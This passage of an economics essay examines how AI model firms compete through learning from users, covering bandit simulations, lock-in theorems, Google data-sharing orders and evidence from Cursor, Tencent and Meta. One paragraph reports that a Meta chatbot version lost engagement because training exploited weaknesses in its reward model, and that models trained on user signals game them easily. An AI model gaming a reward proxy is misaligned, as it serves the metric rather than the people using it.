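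Aridor and colleagues take these low numbers as strong evidence of a death spiral. The numbers do show that the market locks in, but a shortage of data is only one possible cause. A firm that nobody picks also gets no new results, so its reputation stays the same. Users would keep avoiding it even if its algorithm had already found the best style, unless the leader's reputation fell below its own. Where the median is 0, the first user's choice typically decided which firm later users would pick. That user compared two averages of 20 results, before either firm had more data than the other. An average of 20 yes-or-no results has a standard deviation of about 0.11 when the true rate is 50%, so luck plays a large part in that choice.

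Fast lock-in doesn't always favour the greedy firm. On needle-in-haystack problems with a warm start of 250, the median is also 0, but Thompson sampling gets 62% of the market.

### Adding users who choose at random

The lock-in depends on users never trying the losing firm again. Aridor and colleagues relaxed this assumption by having one user in ten pick a firm at random, which guarantees the worse-looking firm about 5% of users. They kept the warm start at 20 and ran the market longer. The table shows Thompson sampling's market share against greedy.

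| Problems and users | After 2,000 users | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, nobody random | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Heavy-tailed, one in ten random | 43% | 66% | 76% |
| Uniform, one in ten random | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| Needle-in-haystack, one in ten random | 55% | 56% | 58% |

In the first row, the exploring firm gains nothing from time alone. With random users, it slowly gets data that it doesn't have to compete for. After 5,000 users, each firm has had about 250 random users, the same number that reversed the result when they all came at the start. If we read the heavy-tailed shares as running totals, Thompson sampling gets about 81% of the users between the 2,000th and the 5,000th and 86% of those after that, out of a possible 95%. The outcome also depends less on chance, since the variance between runs drops from 0.21 to 0.026 by the end.

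This agrees with the theorem for HardMax with random users. The learning phase can be long here too. On uniform problems, Thompson sampling is still behind after 5,000 users. Epsilon-greedy gains even more slowly. On heavy-tailed problems, greedy still has 52% of the market against it after 10,000 users, although the text of the joint paper describes epsilon-greedy as ahead.

### One firm arrives first

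A firm can also gain users without competing for them by arriving early. In the next simulations, one firm (the incumbent) serves some users alone before the other (the entrant) appears. After that, users choose by reputation as before, and none choose at random. With a head start of 200 users and a warm start of 20, the incumbent has served 220 users when competition begins and the entrant has served 20. The entrant then gets the following shares on heavy-tailed problems.

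| Entrant's algorithm | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent uses epsilon-greedy | Incumbent is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 8.3% | 17% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.5% | 25% | 23% |
| Greedy | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The incumbent keeps most users by choosing Thompson sampling, whatever the entrant does. While it is alone, users can't leave for a rival after a bad answer, so only its quality when the entrant arrives matters. The entrant faces a competitor that has finished most of its exploring, and its best reply is to be greedy and rely on a lucky start.

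Greedy isn't always the late entrant's best choice. On needle-in-haystack problems, the entrant does best with Thompson sampling. Against an incumbent that also uses it, the entrant gets 17% of the market, compared with 9% if it uses greedy. On uniform problems, greedy and epsilon-greedy do about equally well, so the tie-breaking rule again favours greedy.

The head start also has to be long enough to give the incumbent a reason to explore. When it is only 50 users on heavy-tailed problems, a greedy entrant gets 39% of the market against an incumbent that uses Thompson sampling but 33% against a greedy one. Both firms are then better off being greedy, as they are with no head start. A firm that expects a rival within weeks may therefore have no more reason to explore than one that already has a rival.

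Lengthening the head start further mostly helps an incumbent that explores. When the incumbent uses Thompson sampling, the greedy entrant's share falls from 39% with a 50-user head start to 12% with 200 users and 9% with 500. When the incumbent is greedy, the entrant's share falls only from 33% to 30% at both longer head starts. A longer head start also gives the greedy incumbent more data, but much of it concerns a style it had already settled on.

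### Separating data from reputation

An early firm has two advantages over a late one. It has learned more about the styles, and it has a track record that users can see. Aridor and colleagues separated these advantages by removing one at a time. In one experiment, the incumbent keeps what it learned during the head start, but its results from that period don't count towards its reputation. In the other, it keeps its reputation but loses the data. The table shows how a greedy entrant does on heavy-tailed problems when the incumbent has a 200-user head start.

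| Incumbent's algorithm | No head start | Reputation only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 34% | 15% | 12% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 63% | 40% | 39% | 36% |
| Greedy | 50% | 33% | 33% | 30% |

The entrant loses many users even when the incumbent has only one of the two advantages. Data matters more than reputation if the incumbent uses Thompson sampling, because it learns more from the same 200 users than a greedy firm would. With the other two algorithms, data and reputation matter about equally. The difference is smaller in other families of problems. On needle-in-haystack problems, the greedy entrant gets 18% of the market against an exploring incumbent with only a data advantage and 19% against one with only a reputation advantage.

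Aridor and colleagues conclude that competition amplifies even a small data advantage into a large difference in market share. They contrast this with earlier economic research, which found diminishing returns to additional data but, they say, looked at firms learning in isolation. Their point about amplification is sound, but whether the advantage is small depends on the comparison. Two hundred users are few compared with the 2,000 who follow, but they give the incumbent eleven times as much data as the entrant has on its first day. Some of the amplification must also come from HardMax, and with smoother choices the same data advantage should move fewer people.

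### Are users better off, and compared with what?

Aridor and colleagues compared welfare by adding up regret over all users, with the firms in each market using the algorithms they would choose. When both firms enter together, both are greedy. When the incumbent has a head start, it uses Thompson sampling and the entrant is greedy. The comparison also includes a monopolist, which Aridor and colleagues assumed to be greedy.

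Users did best when one firm had a head start, nearly as well as if a single firm had served everybody with Thompson sampling. They did worse under simultaneous entry and under monopoly, and about equally well in both.

That last result compares two greedy firms with one greedy firm, so it doesn't show that competition is harmless compared with monopoly. A monopolist's users have nowhere else to go, so every algorithm gives it the whole market, and Aridor and colleagues assume it uses the greedy one because that is the cheapest to build. They consider this plausible for free services funded by advertising, and say that they include monopoly "for comparison only".

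The ranking would reverse if the monopolist's income rose with user satisfaction, because it would then explore and would learn from every user. In these simulations, its users would do about as well as those in the head-start market and much better than those under simultaneous entry. The simulations therefore can't establish whether competition makes firms explore less than a monopolist would. They do show that two firms that start on equal terms, with few free users, can explore less than a firm that has the market to itself before a rival arrives.

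The head-start result does not favour monopoly either. The incumbent explores because it will soon have to compete. If the rival never came, the incumbent would be greedy again under the assumption about costs.

The welfare figures also leave out some of the usual reasons to worry about a dominant firm. The incumbent ends up with 88% of the market against a greedy entrant in the heavy-tailed case, but it can't raise prices because the model has none. The ten styles also never change, so a firm that has found the best one can stop exploring without harming anyone. Aridor and colleagues leave it to future work to study markets where quality keeps changing. If better styles kept appearing, users would depend on the dominant firm to keep looking for them, but it would have little competition to make it do so.

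In the recommendation model of Cao, Ma and colleagues, competing firms explored less than a monopoly. Investing in a forward-looking algorithm can become a prisoner's dilemma for competing firms, where each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. But such an algorithm always benefits users under competition, even when the firms lose by investing in it.

In simulations by Aridor and colleagues, increasing the number of greedy firms that all started together never raised welfare and in places lowered it slightly. The market also took longer to settle. More firms could have helped, because several greedy firms are less likely to all get stuck on poor styles, and users could move to one that found a good style. A likely reason they didn't help is that each firm learns from fewer users, and users choosing between noisy reputations can't reliably tell a good firm from a lucky one.

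This result may depend on every user having the same chance of liking a given style. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) used mathematical analysis and experiments on real datasets to study competing prediction services whose users differ. Competition led each service to specialise in some groups of users and to get worse for the population as a whole. Either too few or too many competitors could lower overall quality for users. When people want different things from an assistant, a second or third firm can serve users whom the first serves badly, a benefit that the ten-style simulations exclude by assumption.

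## The case that a large user base, not lost exploration, is the problem

In the markets described so far, each user asks only one question. A subscriber to a real assistant asks hundreds, and so benefits from what the firm learns. In the A/B example, the exploring firm is ahead from the third answer on, so anyone who plans to ask at least three questions and cares about them equally should prefer it.

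*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models firms that learn from the users they compete for. In this model, competition does not force firms to give up exploration. But users can still end up with a poor assistant, because a firm with many users has so much data that even an inferior algorithm is good enough to keep them.

### Users who stay

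As before, two firms each commit to a learning algorithm, charge nothing and compete for users. But this time $N$ users choose a firm at the same time and stay with it throughout. Each user asks one question per round. At the end of each round, the firm learns from all its users' results together, so 100 users give it 100 times as much data per round as one user. Users care about their total satisfaction over all rounds, perhaps giving less weight to later ones.

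Write $R_A(n)$ for the utility that each user gets over the whole period from a firm that uses algorithm $A$ and has $n$ users. The measure of how well the market treats people is the user quality level, the utility a user gets once firms have chosen their algorithms and users have chosen their firms:

$$Q(A_1, A_2) = \min_{\mathbf{p},\, i}\; U_i(\mathbf{p}; A_1, A_2).$$

Here $i$ is a user and $\mathbf{p}$ is a stable allocation of users to firms, meaning that no user would gain by switching alone. Several allocations can be stable, so the definition uses the worst one and the worst-off user in it. The theorems would be the same for any other stable allocation or user.

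Theorem 1 covers a market with a single user. In equilibrium that user always gets $\max_A R_A(1)$, the most any available algorithm could provide. If neither firm offered the best algorithm, either could win the user by adopting it. Two firms are enough for this, just as two sellers of an identical product are enough to drive its price down to cost in the textbook model.

### Does greedy learning serve short-sighted users?

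Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the HardMax theorem, in which both firms end up greedy, as competition working well, because users who care only about their next answer get the algorithm that provides the best next answer. Their own model gives a similar result when users put no weight on later rounds. Only the first answer then matters, and the firm gives it before it has learned from anybody, so the size of the user base makes no difference and these users do as well as they could.

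They add that their findings do not conflict with those of Aridor and colleagues, which is true of the mathematics. Nobody in the greedy market could have found a better answer at the moment of choosing. But users arrive one after another, so later users get the benefit of a trial. With 1,000 users in the A/B example, greedy firms spare the first user a loss of 0.12 but deny each of the other 999 an equal gain.

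It is also odd to call the first user "short-sighted", because that user has no future questions to neglect. If people had to choose a firm before learning their place in the queue, they would choose the explorer, because they would expect 0.72 from it and 0.60 from the greedy firm. So competition gives each user what that user wants and still leaves users as a whole worse off. Subscribers to an assistant are somewhere between the two models. Someone who gets a bad experimental answer in March may benefit from the result in June, but most of the benefit goes to other users.

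### A better assistant that nobody joins

The problem in the new model starts when there is more than one user. Suppose 100 people all use an old assistant, and a rival with a better algorithm appears. The table shows each user's average satisfaction.

| Algorithm | With one user | With 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Better | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The rival's algorithm is better at either size. But a person who leaves the old assistant alone exchanges 0.70 for 0.65, so nobody leaves, even though everyone would gain 0.10 if they all moved together. In general, all $N$ users stay with firm 1 if

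$$R_{A_1}(N) \geq R_{A_2}(1).$$

This can break down even if only some users move. If the better algorithm reached 0.72 with ten users, a group of ten could leave together and gain. If ten users picked it by chance, the other 90 would then prefer it, so free users matter here as they do in the bandit model. An employer can also move many people at once. But if the newcomer followed OpenAI's default of not training on business customers' conversations, it wouldn't learn from those users.

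A divided market isn't stable in the model. Suppose firm 1 has $N_1$ users, firm 2 has $N_2$, and nobody wants to switch. Then firm 2's users must get at least $R_{A_1}(N_1+1)$, which is what one of them would get by joining firm 1. That is more than firm 1's own users get, because an extra user brings extra data. By the same argument, firm 1's users must get more than firm 2's, and both can't be true. So everyone ends up with one firm. Any real market in which several assistants keep their users must differ from the model somehow, for instance because people want different things.

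Theorem 3 sets limits on how good or bad the result can be. In any equilibrium with separate data,

$$\max_A R_A(1) \;\leq\; Q(A_1,A_2) \;\leq\; \max_A R_A(N).$$

The lower limit is the single-user optimum, which is the best any algorithm could do with one person's data, and the upper limit is the best any algorithm could do with everyone's data. Theorem 2 shows that every level between these limits is possible in some equilibrium where both firms use the same algorithm. Both theorems assume that having more users never makes a firm's service worse, and Theorem 2 also assumes that firms can choose algorithms of every intermediate quality.

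If 0.65 and 0.80 in the table are the best possible figures for one user and for 100, the old firm could let its quality fall from 0.70 to 0.65 without losing anyone. A rival could win users one at a time only if the old firm's quality fell below 0.65.

Neither firm adopts the better algorithm, even when it costs nothing, because each firm judges an algorithm by the fewest users it could end up with. When both firms offer the same service, that number is zero, because everyone might choose the other firm. A firm that improves its algorithm could still end up with nobody, so it sees no gain. The lower-quality equilibria would disappear if users reliably gathered at the firm with the better algorithm, for example because reviewers told them which one it was. If firms were instead optimistic and judged an algorithm by the most users it could attract, any pair of identical algorithms, however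 bad, would be an equilibrium.

An incumbent in this position can also explore without losing its users, unlike an explorer under HardMax. If its service is worth 0.70 and the rival's is worth 0.65 to a lone user, it can run a trial that lowers the value of its service by up to 0.05 on average over the whole period. But it has no particular reason to explore, because it would keep its users without doing so.

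### Arriving first

The equilibrium a market reaches depends partly on which firm enters first. A firm that enters slightly before its rival gets all the users and needs to offer only the single-user optimum to keep them. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that early entry can lead to the worst equilibrium in the range, and that a longer head start makes the outcome worse because the first firm also collects data before its rival enters.

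In the simulations by Aridor and colleagues, by contrast, users did best when one firm had a head start. The results differ because of what the incumbent gains by improving. In the simulations, it started with a visible reputation, a rival was due to enter, and a better algorithm let it keep more of the market. In the newer model, it has every user once it meets a low standard, so it gains nothing by improving further. A head start therefore helps users only if the incumbent would lose some of them by not improving.

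Other motives can determine what a firm offers its users when user numbers don't. A firm that cares about its reputation may offer more than it has to, while one that earns money from recommending certain content may offer less.

The lower limit also relies on users gathering at one firm. If they instead choose at random and split about evenly, each firm learns from only half of them, and the user quality level can fall below the single-user optimum. This happens when an algorithm is barely good enough with data from all 100 users and each firm has data from only 50.

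### How much lock-in can cost

The gap between the two limits depends on how much other people's data is worth. Take an algorithm whose total regret after $n$ answers is about $c\sqrt{n}$, the rate for Thompson sampling. A user alone with a firm for $T$ rounds generates $T$ answers and bears all the regret, $c\sqrt{T}$. With $N$ users the firm gives $NT$ answers, so total regret is $c\sqrt{NT}$, and each user's share is

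$$\frac{c\sqrt{NT}}{N} = c\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}.$$

The informal version in the paper omits the division by $N$, and this omission would make a larger user base harmful. The calculation ignores the delay from updating only once per round, but that delay matters little over a long period.

With $c = 1$, a person who asks 1,000 questions alone loses about 32 satisfactory answers compared with always getting the best style. With 100 users sharing the learning, each loses about 3. A user therefore gets about 29 fewer satisfactory answers per 1,000 questions in the worst equilibrium than in the best. This difference never exceeds 32, even with millions of users. The loss per question also shrinks over time, since someone who asks 10,000 questions loses at most 100 satisfactory answers, or 1%.

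That mild-sounding result assumes that one person's questions are enough to learn from. Regret also grows with the number of styles, $k$, roughly like $\sqrt{kT}$. With 1,000 styles and 1,000 questions, this comes to 1,000, the most anyone could lose. A firm with one user would have just enough questions to try each style once. The lower limit then guarantees almost nothing, and an incumbent can be very bad before anyone leaves.

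Data from sources other than a firm's own users raises the limit again. The model allows for background information that both firms see whether or not they have users. For an assistant, this could include public text or the judgements of hired raters. The more a newcomer can learn from this information, the better it can serve its first user, and the better the incumbent must be to keep its users. Lock-in is therefore weaker when an assistant's quality depends less on data from its own users.

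### Investment, prices and different tastes

Economists have reached similar conclusions without using bandit models. In *Competing with Big Data* (2021), Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller model two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality. Improvement costs less for the firm with more user data, which helps it attract more users and lowers its costs further. Under mild conditions, the market tips towards one firm. After that, neither firm has much incentive to innovate, because the smaller one can't catch up at a reasonable cost and the larger one faces little threat.

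Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), let firms set prices and distinguish learning across users from learning about one user over time. Learning about one user resembles an assistant's memory and ties customers to a firm one by one, whereas learning across users creates the coordination problem in the table above. The size of the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve. If the leader's quality has nearly levelled off, more data adds little to its service but could greatly improve a newcomer's. The newcomer can also offset its early disadvantage by charging less. In the 100-user example, it needs to offer the first person to switch a discount worth a little more than 0.05.

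In all these models, one user's data is equally useful for everyone else. When Ginart and colleagues dropped that assumption, competing services specialised. Sarah Dean and colleagues, in *Multi-Learner Risk Reduction under Endogenous Participation Dynamics* (2022), studied the same process for groups of users and firms that keep retraining. Each firm adjusts its model to the mix of people it currently serves, and each group shifts towards the firm that serves it better. That firm then trains on more data from the group, which makes its model even better for that group and less suited to others.

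Specialisation weakens lock-in. Suppose that 20 of the 100 users mostly want help with poetry, and that the incumbent, having learned mainly from the other 80, satisfies them only 60% of the time. It satisfies the others 72.5% of the time, so its average is still 70%. The rival's 65% is then enough to attract a poetry user, and each one who moves makes the rival more attractive to the next. The incumbent keeps the 80 mainstream users, who are no better off. Each firm in such a model retrains on the data it has and doesn't choose how much to explore, so these results show how users may divide between firms but not which learning method a firm would pick to win them.

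### What changes when firms share data

If lock-in comes from one firm having all the data, an obvious remedy is to make the firms share it. A person who moved alone to the better assistant would then benefit straight away from what 100 users had taught both firms. But users could also leave a firm that explores and still benefit from what it learns.

Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has a safe arm, which pays a known amount $s$, and a risky arm, whose average payoff is either high ($h$) or low ($l$). The firms know only the probability $p$ that the risky arm's average payoff is $h$, and they update $p$ as results come in. In the A/B example, style A is the safe arm and style B is the risky one, with $p = 0.4$. A greedy firm would use B only if $ph + (1-p)l \geq s$, which requires $p \geq 0.57$.

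To see how free-riding works, suppose 100 users are divided between two firms that share all their data. In one trial round, either firm can give style B to some of its users, and a single trial reveals to both firms which kind B is. Each user then asks ten more questions. A user who gets B loses 0.12 on average in the trial round. If any user gets B, all 100 gain an average of 0.12 on each of the ten later questions.

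| | Chance that a given user gets B | Chance that nobody does | Average gain per user over greedy firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user alone | 100% | 0% | 1.08 |
| 100 users, best common policy | 6.7% | 0.1% | 1.19 |
| 100 users, equilibrium with shared data | 2.3% | 9.8% | 1.08 |

Competing firms can't sustain the best common policy. If all the other users face a 6.7% chance of getting B, somebody is almost certain to try it. A user who moves to a firm that never uses B avoids an average loss of 0.008 and gives up almost nothing. Firms therefore use B less, until the risk that nobody tries it is large enough to make a user indifferent about trying it. Sharing then has no benefit, because a user who tries B learns everything from that one trial and gains nothing from the other 99 users. The expected gain is 1.08, the same as this user would get alone.

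With separate data, the best policy can survive because a user who left the exploring firm would also lose the benefit of its data, and would get 1.08 instead of 1.19. Users' dependence on a firm's data lets an incumbent become complacent, but it also lets the firm spread the losses from exploration over its users without driving them away.

The example exaggerates the loss because one trial removes all uncertainty. When results are noisy, other people's trials remain useful even to someone who experiments. Theorem 4 covers users who weigh all rounds equally and firms that also receive some background information. It shows that, for any starting belief about the risky arm, some version of the problem has only one possible user quality level in symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same algorithm. That level is strictly between the single-user optimum and the best possible with everyone's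 data. Theorem 5 gives a similar result for users who discount the future and firms with no background information, except that the level may equal the single-user optimum. These theorems concern particular safe-and-risky problems, so they don't prove that sharing falls short in every market. Theorem 7 shows more generally that sharing can't push user quality in a symmetric equilibrium below the single-user optimum, as long as other people's data never makes an algorithm worse for a user.

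The proofs of Theorems 4 and 5 rely on research into strategic experimentation, in which several people face the same uncertain options and learn from one another's results. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris set out the basic game in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). Each player divides their time between a safe arm and a risky arm, and everyone sees all the results. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that an algorithm is a symmetric equilibrium for two firms with shared data exactly when it is one for the players in this game. Competition makes a firm act just as a user would, and each user would like the others to do more of the exploring.

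A cooperating group would use the risky arm full-time while the probability that it was good stayed above a threshold, and drop it below that. Bolton and Harris found that individuals instead taper off, giving the risky arm only part of their time over a range of beliefs. They also found an encouragement effect that partly offsets free-riding. A player who gets good results prompts others to experiment more, and then learns from their experiments. This gives each player an extra reason to experiment, but they still experiment less than the cooperating group would.

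Whether sharing helps users therefore depends on what it replaces. In the setting of Theorem 4, sharing is better for users than the worst outcome with separate data and worse than the best. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that a regulator would do better to keep data separate and steer the market to a good equilibrium. That is true in the model, but it is hard to act on because they don't describe how to steer the market. A regulator facing a dominant firm with a mediocre service can't assume that the best equilibrium is available.

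### The orders to share Google's search data

Courts and regulators are already trying data sharing in web search. A US court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, largely by paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief is one side's account, but it quotes the court's findings at length. The court described a data feedback loop in which the larger search engine also earns more from advertising and can spend that money on more default placements.

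Google's case differs somewhat from the lock-in of the 100-user example, where users stay because they correctly judge that the larger firm is better for them. Many of Google's users had never chosen it, and the court found that many didn't know there was a default or that they could change it. Sharing data would make rivals better, but wouldn't by itself lead these users to notice the improvement. The government also wanted the court to ban Google's payments for default placement. The court refused, and the government has appealed on that point.

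The December 2025 judgment requires Google to give "qualified competitors" a single snapshot of part of its search index and certain data on how users search. AI companies can qualify if they meet privacy and security standards and plan to compete in or with the search market. Qualified competitors can also use Google's search results for five years, for up to 40% of their queries in the first year and a falling share after that. The data comes from web search, so it could help an assistant find and rank pages, but it doesn't record how people react to an assistant's answers.

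The terms limit free-riding in ways that the model's complete pooling does not. A single snapshot leaves out pages that Google adds to its index later, and the declining cap on borrowed results forces rivals to build their own systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court changed the government's original data-sharing proposal partly to protect the incentives of both Google and its competitors to innovate. Google's rivals can also learn from its users while Google can't learn from theirs, whereas the theorems on shared data assume a common pool and firms that use the same algorithm. The theorems identify a risk in the remedy but don't predict its size.

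The remedy is still under appeal. MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026) reports that Google asked the trial court in January 2026 to let it withhold the index and user data during the appeal. The government called the request premature because the sharing would not begin for many months, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides have asked it to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

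The European Union's version is closer to the model's common pool. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, starting in January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). Both AI chatbots and search engines qualify to receive the data. They get daily records for five years at cost-based prices (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google has appealed and warned of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

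Daily records of which results Google showed and which ones people clicked would contain much of what Google learns from trying a new ranking. If the prices cover only the cost of supplying the data, rivals would pay nothing towards the searches that went badly. The free-riding argument therefore applies more strongly to the European order than to the American one. But Google would still be using the new ranking before anyone else could copy it, and with about 89% of European search traffic, by Davison's figure, it would get most of the benefit from an improvement. In the equilibrium with 100 users, by contrast, nobody gets more than a hundredth of the benefit.

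### Copying a rival's answers

Firms can also share data without meaning to. A firm can send questions to a rival's assistant and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention a similar possibility in web search, where engines can query each other and effectively build a shared pool of information.

A newcomer can break lock-in by copying the incumbent. In the 100-user example, the newcomer was worth 0.65 to its first user because it had no data. If it could raise this to 0.71 by training on the incumbent's answers, that user would switch, and so would everyone else. A large user base therefore protects a firm only to the extent that competitors can't use its answers to learn what it has learned from those users.

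Copying also brings back free-riding. Suppose that one firm plans to try style B on its first user, and its rival plans to serve style A until it can copy whichever style the explorer settles on. The copier offers the first user 0.60 and the explorer offers 0.48. After the trial, both offer 0.72. Under HardMax, the first user chooses the copier, so the trial never takes place. If a few users choose at random, one of them will eventually choose the explorer and receive 0.48 instead of 0.60, and the trial will improve both assistants. The explorer then gains a lead only if copying takes time. If the copier needs 100 more arrivals to catch up, the explorer is 0.12 better throughout that period and can use that lead to attract users.

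Copied answers also contain less information than a shared database. They show which style the rival uses but not how satisfied its users were. If the explorer tries style B and drops it, the copier sees only style A and can't tell whether B failed or nobody tried it. A copier can therefore match its rival's successful styles, but it would have to repeat many of the rival's failures to find a better one.

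## Does an assistant's quality depend on its own traffic?

The death spiral in the bandit model and the lock-in in the 100-user market are serious threats only if an assistant gets noticeably better by learning from its own users. If assistants, including newcomers, can reach the same quality by other means, losing users lowers their revenue but has little effect on the quality of their answers.

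The best evidence that a firm's own traffic matters comes from coding assistants. Programmers show what they think of a suggestion by keeping, changing or deleting it, so the firm doesn't have to ask them.

### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and lets them accept it with one key. Tab runs on every keystroke and cursor movement, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning.

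1. Tab responds to live requests. Its output is partly random, so it doesn't always do the same thing in similar situations.
2. Cursor turns each reaction into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
3. Cursor trains the model on these rewards.
4. Cursor releases the new version and collects reactions to it.

One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

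$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so Tab should learn to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps users, because unwanted suggestions interrupt them, but it is not evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

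Cursor used a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests on the new version and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse at anything. The company reports these changes from A/B tests with Composer 1.5.

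| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are changes in what real users did, which most research on learning from feedback can't measure, but they are small. If the figures are relative changes and users had been keeping 80 edits in 100, they would now keep about 82. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also say that Composer is trained mainly in simulated coding environments. Live training corrects for the simulation's errors, which are mainly in the behaviour of the person giving the instructions.

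Both loops are unusually dependent on a firm's own traffic. The method uses reactions to the current version's answers to improve that version, so Cursor has to release each new version to get usable data for the next step. Another firm's logs would be a poor substitute because a different model wrote the answers, so an order to share logs would not enable a rival to run this loop. The rewards are also noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them. A firm with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would need about seven months to collect what Cursor collects in five hours.

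Other methods need far less. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code programmers ended up with, whether or not they had accepted a suggestion. When a programmer's editor requests a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It tracks what appears between them until the programmer moves on, and treats the final code there as the right answer. A larger model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The researchers then fine-tune the completion model on the result.

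Over five months, the acceptance rate among programmers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI's share of the code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate was not just the result of fewer suggestions. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. Data from one group of programmers therefore improved the service for another, as both theories assume.

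The main experiments used a fixed set of only 50,000 examples. More than 10,000 people used the product every day and made about 273 requests each, so 50,000 is less than 2% of one day's requests. Dong and colleagues attribute the five-month rise to better ways of extracting, checking and mixing the examples. Even if only one request in a hundred gave a usable example, a rival with 1,000 equally active daily users could collect 50,000 in under three weeks.

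They also found that scores on an offline test of Python code rose, with some exceptions, as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They argue that the resulting data feedback loop gives the leading product a "strategic moat". But the rival with 1,000 users would need only about ten weeks to collect 200,000 examples, which is a modest obstacle. The scores had not levelled off at that size, however, so a larger set might have helped more.

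### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Someone chatting for fun may have no particular result in mind, unlike a programmer, who needs working code. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and released the last eight after the public launch.

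In each cycle, Meta logs conversations with the current version, filters out unsafe and private material, and selects a varied sample. Trained annotators compare possible replies and pick the more engaging one. Meta trains a reward model on their choices and uses it to train the next version. Meta then runs a week-long A/B test, typically with about 10% of users in each group.

Seven of the eight released versions increased both of Meta's measures, which are how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much they used them if they used them at all ("depth"). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The twelfth version left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, because training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Some of the gains did not come from learning from users. Letting users ask characters for pictures increased breadth by 1.7%,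 and a different training algorithm added 1.5%. Engagement can also rise without benefiting users.

Nie and colleagues isolated the effect of recent traffic by training two copies of the same model, one on users' messages to the latest version and the other on messages to earlier versions. The first did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Both sets of messages came from Meta's users, so the result concerns how recent the data was, not how much Meta had.

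The judgements went out of date too. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted 62% of their choices in a late-December batch, where guessing would get 50%. A model whose training included data from that batch predicted 74%. If data ages this fast, an established firm gains little from logs it collected years ago. A newcomer then has less to catch up on, but it needs a steady flow of current users.

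Users' reactions played a much smaller part than their conversations. Meta trained models to predict several signals from users but kept only two: a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes. It used these only to help select training examples. Models trained directly on such signals could exploit them too easily, and Nie and colleagues write that using the signals well in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question".

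So a company with millions of users still relied on trained annotators for its main reward signal. Its traffic mostly supplied realistic situations for them to judge. A smaller firm can hire annotators too, and it doesn't need millions of conversations to give them enough to judge.

### Training on feedback found in chats

Research on public chat logs separates what users ask for from how they react to the answers. Jin and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, turned complaints in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, into improved answers. They kept the users' messages and had one of Meta's Llama models write all the answers. In this case, at least, a firm could learn from people who had been using a competitor's product.

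Their gains depended heavily on filtering. Training on all the rewritten answers raised the model's score by 2.5 points on their test with real users' requests, but using reward models to discard poor rewrites first increased the gain to 23.4 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount of data from ten.

Another comparison by Jin and colleagues makes users' reactions look less important. They trained one model with a reward that took each user's history into account, and a second on the same requests with a reward that ignored it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the model trained with history scored 77.9% and the other 77.0%, up from 20.9% before training. History made a clear difference only to personalisation, where the scores were 61.0% with it and 52.7% without. That benefit is closer to an assistant's memory than to the shared learning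 in the two theories.

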